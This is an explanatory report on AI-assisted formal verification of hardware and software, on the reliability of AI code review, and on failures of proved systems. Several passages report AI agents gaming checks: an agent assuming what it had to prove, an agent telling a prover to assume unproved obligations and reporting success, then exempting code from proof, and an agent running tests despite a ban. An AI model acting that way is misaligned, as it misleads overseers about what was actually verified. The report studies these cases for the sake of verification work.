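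Kleppmann and de Moura would be right about most software of this type if the yearly cost stayed below what the projects now spend on testing and on fixing the same kinds of bug, and if users found few faults that the proofs should have excluded. The method would remain limited to components such as file readers and encryption code if the specifications grew nearly as long as the programs, or if the developers kept postponing releases to wait for proofs. Anthropic's 239 proofs could give an early indication. If the larger programs among them also needed about 33 lines of proof per instruction, the effort grows in proportion to program size, but if the ratio rises with size, a program as large as SQLite could still be impractical to verify.

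## Proving properties of hardware designs

Chip makers have more reason than most software companies to use proof. A software company can send its customers a corrected version, but a fault in a finished chip usually can't be corrected, and replacing the chips can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chip makers therefore try to find every fault before manufacture.

### How engineers check a chip design

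Engineers describe a digital chip in code. At the register-transfer level (RTL), the code specifies which values the chip stores in its registers and how they change each clock cycle. Software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates and then into a layout that a factory can produce. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that checking the design takes 60–70% of the cost and time of developing a chip. At their busiest, chip projects have on average more engineers checking the design than creating it.

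Most of this checking is simulation. Engineers connect the design to a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Many of the inputs are random within limits the engineers set, and coverage measures guide the choice of further tests.

Engineers also write assertions alongside the RTL, which are properties that must hold whenever the chip runs. For a memory controller, an assertion might require an answer to every request within ten cycles. A simulator reports any assertion that fails during a run, and a model checker can try to prove the same assertion. Engineers also use equivalence checkers to show that two versions of a design, such as the RTL and the gates made from it, always behave alike.

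### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip worked out a quotient one digit at a time, as in long division, and took each digit from a lookup table with missing entries. Intel said that an error in a script had left out five entries. Ken Shirriff studied the chip's circuitry and reported in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) that 16 entries were missing, which he traced to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Only five of the 16 could cause a wrong answer.

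About one in nine billion random pairs of numbers triggered the fault. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 27 billion correct random divisions to rule out a failure rate that low with 95% confidence. But the fault was far more common among some ordinary-looking inputs. When whole numbers below 100 were each reduced by a millionth and then divided, about one in 400 results was wrong by at least one part in a million. Intel at first called the bug "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

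A proof that the Pentium divided correctly would have had to cover every table entry that the chip could use. In this kind of division, each step must leave a remainder small enough for later digits to correct. An attempt to prove this would have failed at the five harmful entries. In *QiMeng-TheoremV*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) give the Pentium bug as a reason to verify chips formally. They explain that proof remained rare for such circuits because earlier projects, such as a proof of the Pentium 4's multiplier, either covered only the high-level algorithm or took months or years of manual work.

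### Two counters

Suppose a design has two 8-bit counters, A and B. Both start at 0, add 1 every cycle and return to 0 after 255. The property to prove is that whenever A is 255, B is too. *Generative AI Augmented Induction-based Formal Verification* (Kumar and Gadde, 2024) uses a 32-bit version of this example.

A model checker can follow the counters for 200 cycles and find no violation. This bounded proof provides almost no assurance, because A doesn't reach 255 until cycle 255. If a fault made B stop at 250, the proof would still succeed.

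A slightly longer run would cover every state this tiny design can reach, because both counters return to 0 after 256 cycles and the sequence repeats. With 32-bit counters, the same run would take more than four billion cycles. Most designs also have inputs, and different inputs can lead to different states in every cycle.

A full proof covers every cycle, however long the chip runs. The usual method is induction, the same kind of argument used to prove the square-root routine correct. The proof must show that the property holds at the start and that, if it holds before a cycle, it still holds afterward.

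The property holds at the start because A is 0, but the second requirement fails. If A is 254 and B is 3, the property holds because A isn't 255. One cycle later, A is 255 and B is 4, so the property fails. The real counters never reach 254 and 3, but the target property doesn't exclude that state, so the model checker has to check it. Excluding this one state doesn't help much, because the same failure occurs for every other wrong value of B when A is 254.

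The invariant A = B completes the proof. It holds at the start, and adding 1 to two equal counters leaves them equal, even when both return to 0. If A = B, then B is 255 whenever A is. Engineers call an extra invariant like this a helper assertion. The model checker has to prove the helper along with the target, so a false helper can't produce a false proof. Kumar and Gadde gave a language model the RTL and the failed induction step, and the model generated this helper.

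Engineers can sometimes avoid a helper by assuming that the property has held for several cycles in a row. For the 8-bit counters, 256 cycles are enough, because A must reach 255 during that time and B must match it then. But if an input can pause both counters, A could stay at 254 and B at 3 for any number of cycles before advancing, so no fixed number of cycles would be enough. The helper A = B still works, because pausing doesn't change either counter.

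Model checkers also look for helpers automatically, usually by combining statements about individual bits. In *CIll*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe a small circuit that needs only one helper, the equality of two sums. An engineer can write it in one line, but a standard model-checking method needs a number of bit-level rules that grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. An AI model that reads the RTL can propose the one-line version.

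### Helpers written by AI agents

Industrial designs can need hundreds of helper assertions. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026), from UCLA and the chip maker NVIDIA, tested whether AI agents could find them, using 587 target properties from 13 families of designs. Five families came from industrial processors and graphics chips, and the largest design had 118,900 lines of RTL. Human experts wrote the industrial targets and reviewed the others.

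The commercial model checker Jasper proved an average of 3.2% of each family's targets by itself. GPT-6.1-sol, working as an ordinary coding agent, raised this to 36.4%. With the researchers' method, AFRA, the same model reached 80.5%. These averages give a family with three targets the same weight as one with 288. Of the 587 individual targets, AFRA proved about 375 (64%) and Jasper alone proved 12. Only AFRA proved all 104 targets of one 68,400-line industrial design.

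Ding and colleagues improved on the ordinary agent in two main ways. They let it write bookkeeping code that can record what the design does, such as how many packets are at each stage of a network device, but can't change the design. They also had Jasper search for loops like the paused counters at 254 and 3. An ordinary agent gets many failed induction steps, because one missing helper makes every helper that depends on it fail. A loop is more informative, since only another helper can remove it. On the industrial designs, the bookkeeping code raised the average from 14.0% to 36.7%, and the loop search raised it further to 74.2%.

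AFRA proved every target in ten of the industrial tasks. Jasper checked each of these tasks in 1.6 to 21 minutes with the finished helpers, but finished none within 12 hours without them. The helpers therefore made checking at least 33 times faster, and in one case at least 454 times faster. These figures exclude the time the agent spent searching for the helpers. Across all the tasks, the search and the check together typically took about an hour and a half. After changing the design, engineers can reuse the helpers to repeat the quick check if the helpers still hold.

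AFRA still failed on many targets. It proved 57% of the targets for CVA6, an open-source processor, and 37% for OpenPiton, an open-source design with many processor cores. Results also varied between runs: on the industrial family with 288 targets, one run proved about 36% and the other about 72%. A failed attempt doesn't show that a target is false, and the engineers can still rely on a bounded proof.

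Spiwack's coding agent sometimes assumed what it was supposed to prove. An agent could do the same here by adding the assumption that A never reaches 255, which would make the target trivial to prove. Ding and colleagues prevented this by copying the agent's assertions into a fresh version of the task and rejecting any set that added assumptions. They don't claim to have automated sign-off, the decision that a design is ready to manufacture, which would also require a complete set of targets.

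### Comparing a whole circuit with a reference

A reference model is a simpler program that defines the right output for every input. A proof that a circuit always matches its reference model covers far more than a list of separate assertions. Cao and colleagues had AI agents write such proofs in Lean for four floating-point arithmetic units, a matrix unit from an NVIDIA accelerator, and PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor.

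A commercial equivalence checker proved the adder correct in 25 seconds but didn't finish any of the other four arithmetic designs within 24 hours. It couldn't express the comparison for the processor. The agents completed all six proofs, in about 7 to 30 hours each. They took eight hours on the adder, so the older kind of tool is still much faster when the problem is easy enough for it.

One circuit was a divider that, like the Pentium's, produces its quotient digit by digit. The reference program divides in a single step, so it has no intermediate remainders to compare with the circuit's. The agents wrote a model of the digit-by-digit method in ordinary whole numbers, and a separate definition of the exact quotient and its rounding. They proved that the circuit matches the model, and that both the model and the reference program give the correctly rounded quotient. The proof took less than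 11 hours and was 35,000 lines long.

The agents ran each of these intermediate models on random inputs before trying to prove anything about it. For a unit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, a million such tests exposed four mistakes in a model. This saved the agents from spending hours trying to prove false statements.

The attempt to prove the PicoRV32 processor correct exposed a bug in how it handles the FENCE instruction, which controls the order of memory operations. FENCE contains a reserved field that processors must ignore, but PicoRV32 treats the field as a register number and sets that register to zero. If the field contains 1 and register 1 contains 5, the 5 is replaced with zero. Programs normally leave this field at zero, so running ordinary software would be unlikely to reveal the bug.

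In February 2026 Su and colleagues had proved that the same processor fully complied with a widely used set of RISC-V checks, except for multiplication and division, which they replaced with simplified stand-ins. Both results can be correct because the two groups used different specifications. A set of checks that doesn't cover what FENCE does to the registers can't reveal this bug. Cao and colleagues compared PicoRV32, which has 1,240 lines, with the official RISC-V model, which has more than 56,000. Their proof also depends on the programs that translate the RTL and the reference models into Lean, and they checked those programs by testing.

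### Wrong, trivial and missing assertions

Engineers have also begun to ask AI models to write the target properties. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model checker can prove an assertion that misstates what the chip should do. If the designer of the two counters makes B stop at 250 by mistake, an AI model that reads the RTL may propose that B never exceeds 250, and the model checker will prove it. A model that reads only the written specification won't copy this mistake, but it may have trouble identifying which RTL signals the specification refers to.

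An assertion can also be trivially true. For example, "if A is 300, B is 7" always holds when A is an 8-bit counter, because A never reaches 300. Tools can catch many such cases by checking whether the condition after "if" can ever occur.

*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) included a check of this kind in an experiment where Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, wrote assertions for 192 designs. When the model could look up details of the design and see the model checker's results, the share of its assertions that the checker proved rose from 43.2% to 82.0%. That share measures agreement with the RTL, which is the right standard only if the RTL is correct. The model also tried to repair disproved assertions, and fully succeeded for 20 of the 101 specifications where it tried.

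The low repair rate limits how useful the system is on correct designs. On a faulty design, a successful repair could be worse than a failed one, because a disproved assertion may be the only sign of a bug, and rewriting the assertion until it passes would remove that sign.

Engineers can judge a set of assertions by deliberately adding faults to the design and checking whether any assertion fails. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) did this for seven designs. AI-written assertions caught 90–100% of the faults in six of them, but only 36.8% in the seventh, a controller for SDRAM, a common type of memory. The proofs for that design covered 500 cycles, and some of the faults had no visible effect within that time. Bounded proofs of the two counters have the same weakness if they stop before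 A reaches 255.

Missing assertions are the hardest to detect. Zheng and colleagues note that most studies score assertions individually. An AI model can therefore score well by writing many simple, correct assertions while leaving out the complicated behaviour where bugs are more likely. Planting faults in the design reveals some of these gaps, but not those for a feature the designer forgot, because that feature has no code to alter.

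### How hardware differs from software

Hardware is well suited to proof for several reasons. A chip has a fixed number of registers, so it has finitely many states, though state explosion still affects most designs. About 80% of projects that use assertions write them in SystemVerilog Assertions, which established commercial tools can check. Processors and arithmetic units often have public reference models, so engineers don't have to write a specification from scratch.

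Larger hardware designs are harder to verify. The largest chips contain hundreds of billions of transistors, and the biggest design in Ding and colleagues' test was only one part of a chip. In the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition, 46 problems were not solved by any tool.

Chips also do many things at once, whereas the libraries in Anthropic's proofs ran in a single thread. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and one processor core writes 1 to x and then 1 to y. Another core that reads y and then x may read the new y but the old x, because cores reorder independent operations to save time. The RISC-V rules allow this for different addresses but forbid a core to read a newer value and then an older one from the same address.

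In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor…*, Lee and Kang (2026) proved that a design with any number of out-of-order cores meets its specification for every program. AI agents wrote most of the proof in Rocq, while the two researchers designed the initial specifications and invariants. The result shows that a concurrent design can be proved correct. But the cores lack some features that make commercial processors fast, such as starting several instructions in the same cycle, and the proof uses an idealised memory instead of real caches.

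Most commercial RTL is secret. Ding and colleagues could not name their five industrial families, so outsiders can't repeat those results the way they could repeat proofs about open-source libraries. Because a company may also be unwilling to send its designs to an outside AI provider, they trained a much smaller open model that a company could run on its own computers. With AFRA, this model proved an average of 32.7% of each family's targets, up from 22.8% before training but far below the 80.5% for GPT-6.1-sol.

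### Where simulation is still the main method

Zheng and colleagues describe simulation as the dominant way to check chips, because it is flexible and handles large designs. Engineers can simulate a complete design without first stating every rule that its parts must follow. When a workload would take a software simulator too long, they load the design into special machines or programmable chips that run it much faster. Model checkers work best on properties of one part of a chip. Timing, side channels and manufacturing faults need separate checks, since an ordinary proof about RTL doesn't cover them.

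Even a small chip that a proof specialist designed with AI can come largely from unproved code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how five AI agents, under Hickey's direction, produced a software system and a small RISC-V processor in five weeks. No person wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. In the version of the processor that Hickey first submitted to a shared manufacturing run, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements (32%) came from parts that the agents had proved in Lean. The agents wrote the RTL for the rest directly. For the later steps from RTL to gates, Hickey used equivalence checkers instead of Lean.

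Engineers could not cut back much on simulation until they could combine proofs about separate parts into a proof about a whole commercial chip, including its caches. They would also need evidence that their assertions cover the specification. A chip company could get some of this evidence from its own records. It could take the RTL of a finished chip as it stood before the last year of simulation and have AI agents write assertions from the specification alone. Its engineers would then count how many of that year's bugs attempts to prove the assertions exposed, and compare the cost with the simulation's. If the attempts exposed nearly all of the bugs at a lower cost, the company could safely move much of its budget from simulation to proof. Faster proofs would make little difference if many of the bugs broke rules that the agents had not written down.

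## How reliable AI is when it reads code without proving or running it

Most programs and chip designs have not been proved correct, and running them takes time, money and a working setup. An AI model can start reading them straight away. But unlike a sound static analyser, it can miss a fault of the kind it is looking for, so the value of its verdicts depends on how often they are wrong.

### Comparing two patches

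Ugare and Chandra, whose template makes an agent give evidence for each claim, measured how reliably an agent could compare pairs of patches for the same bug. The agent had to decide whether both patches would pass and fail exactly the same tests. It could search the project's files, read the tests and run small pieces of Python, but it couldn't run the project itself. The researchers compared its answers with real test results.

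The first 170 pairs of patches were chosen to be hard. In many pairs, the patches looked alike but only one worked. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78.2% of the pairs correctly when it could reason freely. When it had to state its premises and trace each test through the code, it judged 88.8% correctly but took 2.8 times as many steps.

Most of that improvement was on equivalent pairs. The published percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 differed. The template cut Claude's errors from 22 to 7 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on the differing ones. It mostly stopped Claude from reporting differences that didn't matter, and did much less to stop it from overlooking a difference that makes one patch fail, which is the more dangerous mistake.

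For a second test, Ugare and Chandra had Claude compare 200 randomly sampled patches by another AI agent, half of which worked, with the project's accepted fix for each. With the template, Claude was right 93% of the time, though the sample was small and the true figure could be from about 89% to 96%. Without the template it scored 87%, whether it could search the whole project or had to answer at once from the patches and the files they changed. A simple measure of text similarity, which used no AI, reached 73%.

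The template helps by making the agent look up the functions it relies on, which is how the agent caught the misleading "format" function in the Django example.

Even so, three kinds of error remained in the second test:

- The agent assumed what a function did without following it all the way through, although the template told it to.
- The code of an outside library wasn't available, so the agent guessed what a function did from its name.
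- The agent noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it wouldn't affect any test.

"Equivalent" here only means that both patches get the same results on the project's tests. If both contain a fault that the tests miss, a verdict of "equivalent" still counts as correct. Claude may also have seen some of these bugs in its training data. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that this could inflate accuracy, though it should affect the scores with and without the template about equally.

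Finding a fault is harder than comparing two patches. In another experiment, the agent was given a failing test from a Java project and had to identify the lines responsible. Claude's top five guesses included every faulty location for 47.8% of 90 bugs with the template and 43.3% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, did slightly worse with the template than without it.

One of the Java bugs made a program call the same function repeatedly until it crashed. Without the template, Claude identified the function that crashed as the cause, but with the template it traced the crash to an earlier line that had overwritten a table entry so that the entry pointed to itself.

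### What an accuracy of 93% means in practice

An accuracy figure from a test in which half the patches fail doesn't tell a user how often a particular verdict is wrong. That also depends on how many faulty patches there are. Suppose a company compares 1,000 patches with versions known to work, and 5% of them really differ. On the hard pairs, Claude judged 82.9% of the differing pairs and 93.0% of the equivalent ones correctly. At those rates:

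- Of the 50 patches that differ, it catches about 41 and misses about 9.
- Of the 950 that are equivalent, it wrongly reports a difference in about 67.

The company therefore gets about 108 alarms, of which 62% are false. It also gets about 892 verdicts of "equivalent", of which about 1% are wrong. The same calculation gives very different results for other shares of faulty patches:

| Pairs that really differ | Alarms that are false | "Equivalent" verdicts that are wrong |
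|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 5% | 62% | 1% |
| 1% | 89% | 0.2% |

The alarms may be useful even though 62% of them are false. If the company runs the tests only for the 108 patches that raised an alarm, it avoids nearly nine-tenths of the test runs and still catches 41 of the 50 faults. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the other nine would do, which is probably not much if the patches change a website's layout.

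False alarms do more harm when another AI agent acts on them without checking. Imbue (2026), a company that builds coding agents, had an AI reviewer examine 15 tasks that an agent had already solved. The reviewer raised issues in eight. In six of those it only asked for more tests, and in the other two it pointed out real problems or possible edge cases. A second agent then tried to address the issues and broke one of the working solutions, because it changed more than the reviewer had asked for.

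Errors also add up when a decision depends on several verdicts. If each is right 93% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that ten verdicts are all right is

0.93^10 ≈ 0.48.

If errors were independent, each of ten verdicts would have to be right about 99% of the time for a 90% chance that all ten are right. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a library may make the same mistake on every patch that uses it. Such correlation raises the chance that all ten verdicts are right, but it also means that one misunderstanding can let several faults through.

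### Finding bugs with and without a stated rule

Comparing a patch with a known good version is easier than most code review, because reviewers usually have no such version. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary code review, which Anthropic published in December 2026. It used 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed, nine from SQLite and the rest from an image library and two compression libraries. The model received the code without the fix and had to supply inputs that would trigger the bug. It succeeded if the old and fixed versions gave different results on at least one input.

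The researchers tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5. The simplest, having an agent review the code, found 11 of the 21 bugs. Asking for an informal proof that the code was correct found eight. The other two methods combined the model with older tools, one with fuzzing and the other with symbolic execution, in which a tool works out what inputs would send a program down each path. Neither found any of the bugs.

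The researchers then repeated the test but told the model which rule the code should obey. Code review now found 20 of the 21 bugs, and informal proof found all of them. Claude could evidently follow the code well enough to find almost every bug, but it often didn't know what the code should do. This is a strong argument for writing specifications even when nobody intends to prove that the code meets them, although stating the one rule that the code breaks also tells the model where to look.

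The rule hardly helped the older tools. Fuzzing found one bug. The model found 13 bugs while reading the code to set up symbolic execution, but symbolic execution confirmed only two of them.

These scores don't count false alarms. Claude had three runs for each bug, could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and needed only one success. The scores therefore measure how well AI can find bugs when a computer can check every suspicion by running the code. A reader who has only the model's opinion is worse off, because they can't filter out false alarms this way.

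Newer models did much better. Given only the code and not the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs dated back to 2016, so the researchers also asked each model about them without showing it the code, to see whether it already knew them. The researchers also ran a separate search for unknown bugs and found some in macOS, the Rust compiler and the Linux kernel's checker for small user-supplied programs.

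By reading code, AI can find faults that testing has missed. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in projects that had gone through years of fuzzing, partly by looking at past fixes and searching for similar mistakes elsewhere. But a list of the bugs the model found doesn't indicate how many it missed.

Category Labs has examined some of the misses. Its Monad blockchain fixes the order of payments before carrying them out, so it has to decide whether to accept a payment using a slightly outdated balance. So that accounts can still cover their fees, it normally keeps 10 coins in each one in reserve. One early design let users change their reserve, but for a few blocks after a user raised it, Monad could accept a payment whose fee the account couldn't cover.

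Claude Opus 4.6 missed this flaw when it reviewed the design in March 2026, but found it when asked to prove in Rocq that every accepted payment could cover its fee. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported problems that didn't exist, and found the real flaw only after reading an old proof about a different design. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 could find it in an ordinary review.

Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed another bug, in the program that enforces the reserve. A second feature had changed how the program read balances, and the bug appeared only when concurrent payments ran in a particular order. When Category Labs gave Claude the formal specification and asked it to sketch a proof, it produced an invalid one. When asked in the same conversation to look for a counterexample, it found the bug.

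Asking for a proof doesn't always help. Category Labs says agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample almost immediately when asked for one. It now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, and attempts a proof only when the agent can't find any. The company considers its sample too small for firm conclusions, and some of its earlier discussions may have been in the newer models' training data. But a precise rule also helped in Anthropic's larger test.

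*Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* describes a similar result for pKVM, the part of Android that keeps virtual machines separate from each other. An AI agent found four serious, previously unknown bugs while writing specifications for it in C.

### Repairing programs without running them

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how much AI models gain from running code as well as reading it. They gave three coding agents 200 known bugs in Python projects. Each agent tried to repair every bug under five sets of rules, ranging from a ban on running the project to no restrictions. The researchers then ran the official tests on every repair.

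Letting two AI coding agents run the project they were repairing raised the share of bugs they fixed by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, repaired 63% of one set of 100 bugs without running the project and 64% with no restrictions. On the other set, it repaired 64% and 67%, respectively. Codex, using GPT-5.2, repaired 74% of the first set without running the project and 73% with no restrictions, and 73% and 75% of the second. Claude Code also used 56–62% fewer tokens and took roughly half the time when it couldn't run the project. Codex saved much less.

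The experiment was too small to show that running code makes no difference. Lin and colleagues could confidently rule out a gap of more than five points in only one of six comparisons. Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug, and roughly half of those attempts gave it useful information. When the researchers blocked the commands for one set of bugs, Claude Code repaired 63% of them, four points fewer than with no restrictions.

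This is partly because the agents rarely needed help finding the right file. For bugs they repaired both with and without running code, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either case. The tests they chose to run were also poor at exposing their mistakes. Claude Code ran tests on most of the bugs it failed to repair whether or not it was allowed to run code, and at least one test run passed in 81% of those cases. The figure for Codex was 100%. An agent that misunderstands a bug is likely to write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

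A much weaker open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did best when allowed one test run per bug. Without restrictions, test output filled its context window, and it often failed to produce any patch.

Someone still needs to run the repaired program. Without running the projects, the two commercial agents failed on 26–37% of the bugs, and Lin and colleagues knew which repairs had failed only because they ran the official tests. The experiment suggests that an agent can often write a patch without running it, but doesn't settle whether anyone should accept that patch untested. Lin and colleagues add that running code may matter more for other work, such as making a program faster, where an agent has to measure how long each part takes.

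### Checking the explanation instead of the answer

A user could trust a verdict more if something independent checked the reasoning behind it, because a careful explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In one of Ugare and Chandra's tests, Claude had to say whether a program needed its check for a missing folder name. It traced five functions, found a case in which the name could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. That conclusion was wrong because another part of the program already handled that case.

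*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example, a loop that reads a character from a piece of text before checking whether the character's position is within the text. Google's Gemini models sometimes reported that the loop could read past the end, and sometimes declared it safe because they reasoned as if the check came first. In another case, Gemini treated functions called "has_value" and "IsEmpty" as opposites, and it kept making mistakes about them even after the researchers gave it the functions' definitions.

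Their remedy is to have an AI model translate the explanation into simple formal statements, from which an ordinary logic program draws the conclusion. Suppose a program may output only zero, and the agent's explanation states that d is 2 and that the program outputs d. The logic program derives that the rule is broken, even if the agent concluded that the rule was followed.

The method confirmed the agent's explanation for 13 of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, the agent gave eight wrong answers, and the method caught six. The samples are small, and the models are now old.

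A larger problem is that the logic program doesn't check the agent's statements against the code. If the agent misreads d as 0, its statements are still consistent with each other, so the program doesn't catch the mistake. A complete method would also have to show that each statement is true of the code, which Sistla and colleagues leave to future work. A method that could do this reliably would be close to formal verification.

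Keeping a record that others can recheck takes less work. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes down its reasons for a judgement and lists the files it relied on. An automatic check then confirms that the record exists and that the files haven't changed. If a file has changed, the agent must reconsider its judgement. Nothing checks the reasons automatically, but newer models can review them and may find what the first one missed.

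Developers can also have several models review the same code. GitHub has redesigned its code review tool so that several AI reviewers examine each change independently. According to a Korean news report, *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), mixing different models on a budget of three dollars raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%. The gain is useful, but the mixed group still missed about a third of the critical bugs. Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

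### Measurements that are missing

The 93% figure probably understates what AI can do now, because it comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which found five of Anthropic's 21 logic bugs, a third as many as Mythos 5.2. But the results of that bug-finding test can't be converted into a new error rate for patches. A better measurement would repeat Ugare and Chandra's task with current models, on code written after their training ended and with a realistic share of faulty patches. It would also report missed faults and false alarms separately, since a single accuracy figure combines them.

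The sample would also have to be much larger. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one verdict in 1,000 is wrong requires about 3,000 verdicts with no errors, which is 15 times the number of patches in the second test.

Public benchmarks have started to provide some of these numbers. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced a set of representative GitHub code changes with known problems. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, looked up the results in October and reported that the highest-ranked reviewer found 26% of the confirmed problems and that 87.8% of its warnings were correct. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, a warning from this reviewer is much stronger evidence of a problem than the lack of a warning is evidence that the code has none.

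Real projects have no complete list of bugs to score a reviewer against. Category Labs describes a way round this that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs and another finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's bugs, so it has probably found about half of all the bugs, which puts the total at

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

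Together the reviewers have found 25 bugs, so about five remain. This estimate assumes they search independently. If both overlook the same difficult bugs, the overlap is misleadingly large and the estimate is too low. Two copies of the same AI model would be a poor choice of reviewers because they would tend to miss the same bugs.

None of these measurements covers an attacker who writes code to deceive the model reading it. To measure this, a team would have to hide faults in realistic patches, with access to the same model and as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

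### Decisions that can rest on a reading

AI can already read code well enough to search for bugs, provided that someone confirms each report by running the code or examining it closely. A false alarm then wastes some time, but the real bugs it finds are still useful. It can also read well enough to decide which patches to test first when there isn't time to test them all.

It is less clear whether an AI judge that only reads patches is reliable enough for training a coding model. Occasional wrong scores may do little harm if the errors are random. But the model gets the same reward for a patch the judge wrongly accepts as for one that works, so over many thousands of patches it may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Developers who use such a judge would need to keep running a sample of the patches to see whether its error rate rises.

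An AI finding no faults when it reads code is a poor reason to release an encryption library, or to let an agent make hundreds of unattended changes to a payment system. On the hard set, Claude missed about one faulty patch in six. Even a model with a tenth of that miss rate would miss one in 60, and an attacker needs only one missed fault. For decisions like these, developers can use the AI's reading to help choose what to test and which rules to write down, but the evidence for release has to come from tests or proofs.

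## Why proved systems still fail

A valid proof shows that a mathematical description of a design meets a specification. The design can still fail its users if the specification omits or misstates what they wanted, if code that the proof doesn't cover has a fault, or if the real machine differs from the proof's model of it. Programmers have found faults of all three kinds, including several in 2026 in software with machine-checked proofs.

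### Specifications that leave out what mattered

Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet had AI agents write security software together with its proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the resulting collection of about 78,000 lines, which includes ciphers, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and programs for the internet protocols TLS and SSH. The agents worked in SPARK, a version of the Ada language limited to features that a tool can analyse. The tool, GNATprove, divides a proof into small claims called proof obligations, such as that an index always falls inside its array. It proved all but a few of the 49,280 obligations, and the rest needed a second prover. About a tenth of the 49,280 belonged to a component that a person had written.

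For the rest of the collection, the human supervisor chose between the agents' suggestions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs. Supervising the work on FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant methods, took about six hours. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof, or 40 times as long. After allowing for review and preparing the agents' instructions, Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single comparison.

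The number of obligations is also a poor measure of how much has been proved. For the AES cipher and some other components, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For every quantum-resistant method and every network protocol, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and two serious faults were in code that met this standard.

FrodoKEM hides a message in a grid of numbers, with a few bits of the message in each number. The number of bits depends on the security level, but the agent's code always used two, which is right only for the lowest level. The code never overflowed or read outside an array, so GNATprove reported no errors. The code also passed the official tests for the lowest level. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with values published alongside a standard, exposed the fault at the higher levels.

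The other fault was in SSH, the protocol that programmers use to log in to remote computers. The two computers first agree on a secret K and a fingerprint H of their conversation. Each then computes several encryption keys, using a different letter X for each key. The standard requires

key = HASH(K, H, X, session number),

but the agent wrote

key = HASH(K, X, H, session number).

K and H were both correct, so the two computers completed the key exchange normally. The fault appeared only when the agent's program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, the most common SSH program. If the agent had tested its program only against another copy of the same program, both copies would have computed the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's packets without error.

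Philipp presents the FrodoKEM fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification. It could equally be called a missing specification, since nobody had stated how many bits the code should use. A proof obligation with the right number would have failed, as would one with the right order of the SSH fields. Other requirements are harder to state. The collection's messaging program has its own graphics, and no proof obligation expresses whether its screens look acceptable or respond smoothly.

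An agent can also shrink what a proof covers. In an early version of another encryption method, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent later began marking code as exempt from proof instead. Philipp couldn't ban that automatically, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be exempt.

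### Code outside the proof

De Moura's main example, a compression library called lean-zip, shows how much can depend on code exempt from verification. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent was told to attack the library, with the theorems and documentation removed to hide that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105 million runs in total, and found two faults.

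One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which none of the project's theorems covered. A ZIP archive states the size of each compressed item, and the reader requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive could therefore state a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and crash the program. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size against the file size.

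The other fault was in Lean's runtime. When a program asks for an array of n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If an archive claims a size of 2^64 − 1, the sum is

24 + 2^64 − 1 = 2^64 + 23,

which is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read a much larger amount into them. Every version of Lean up to that point had this fault.

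Both attacks on lean-zip began when the archive reader passed on an unchecked number, so one comparison would have stopped both. Proving that the reader never requests more memory than the file can fill would have required adding that comparison.

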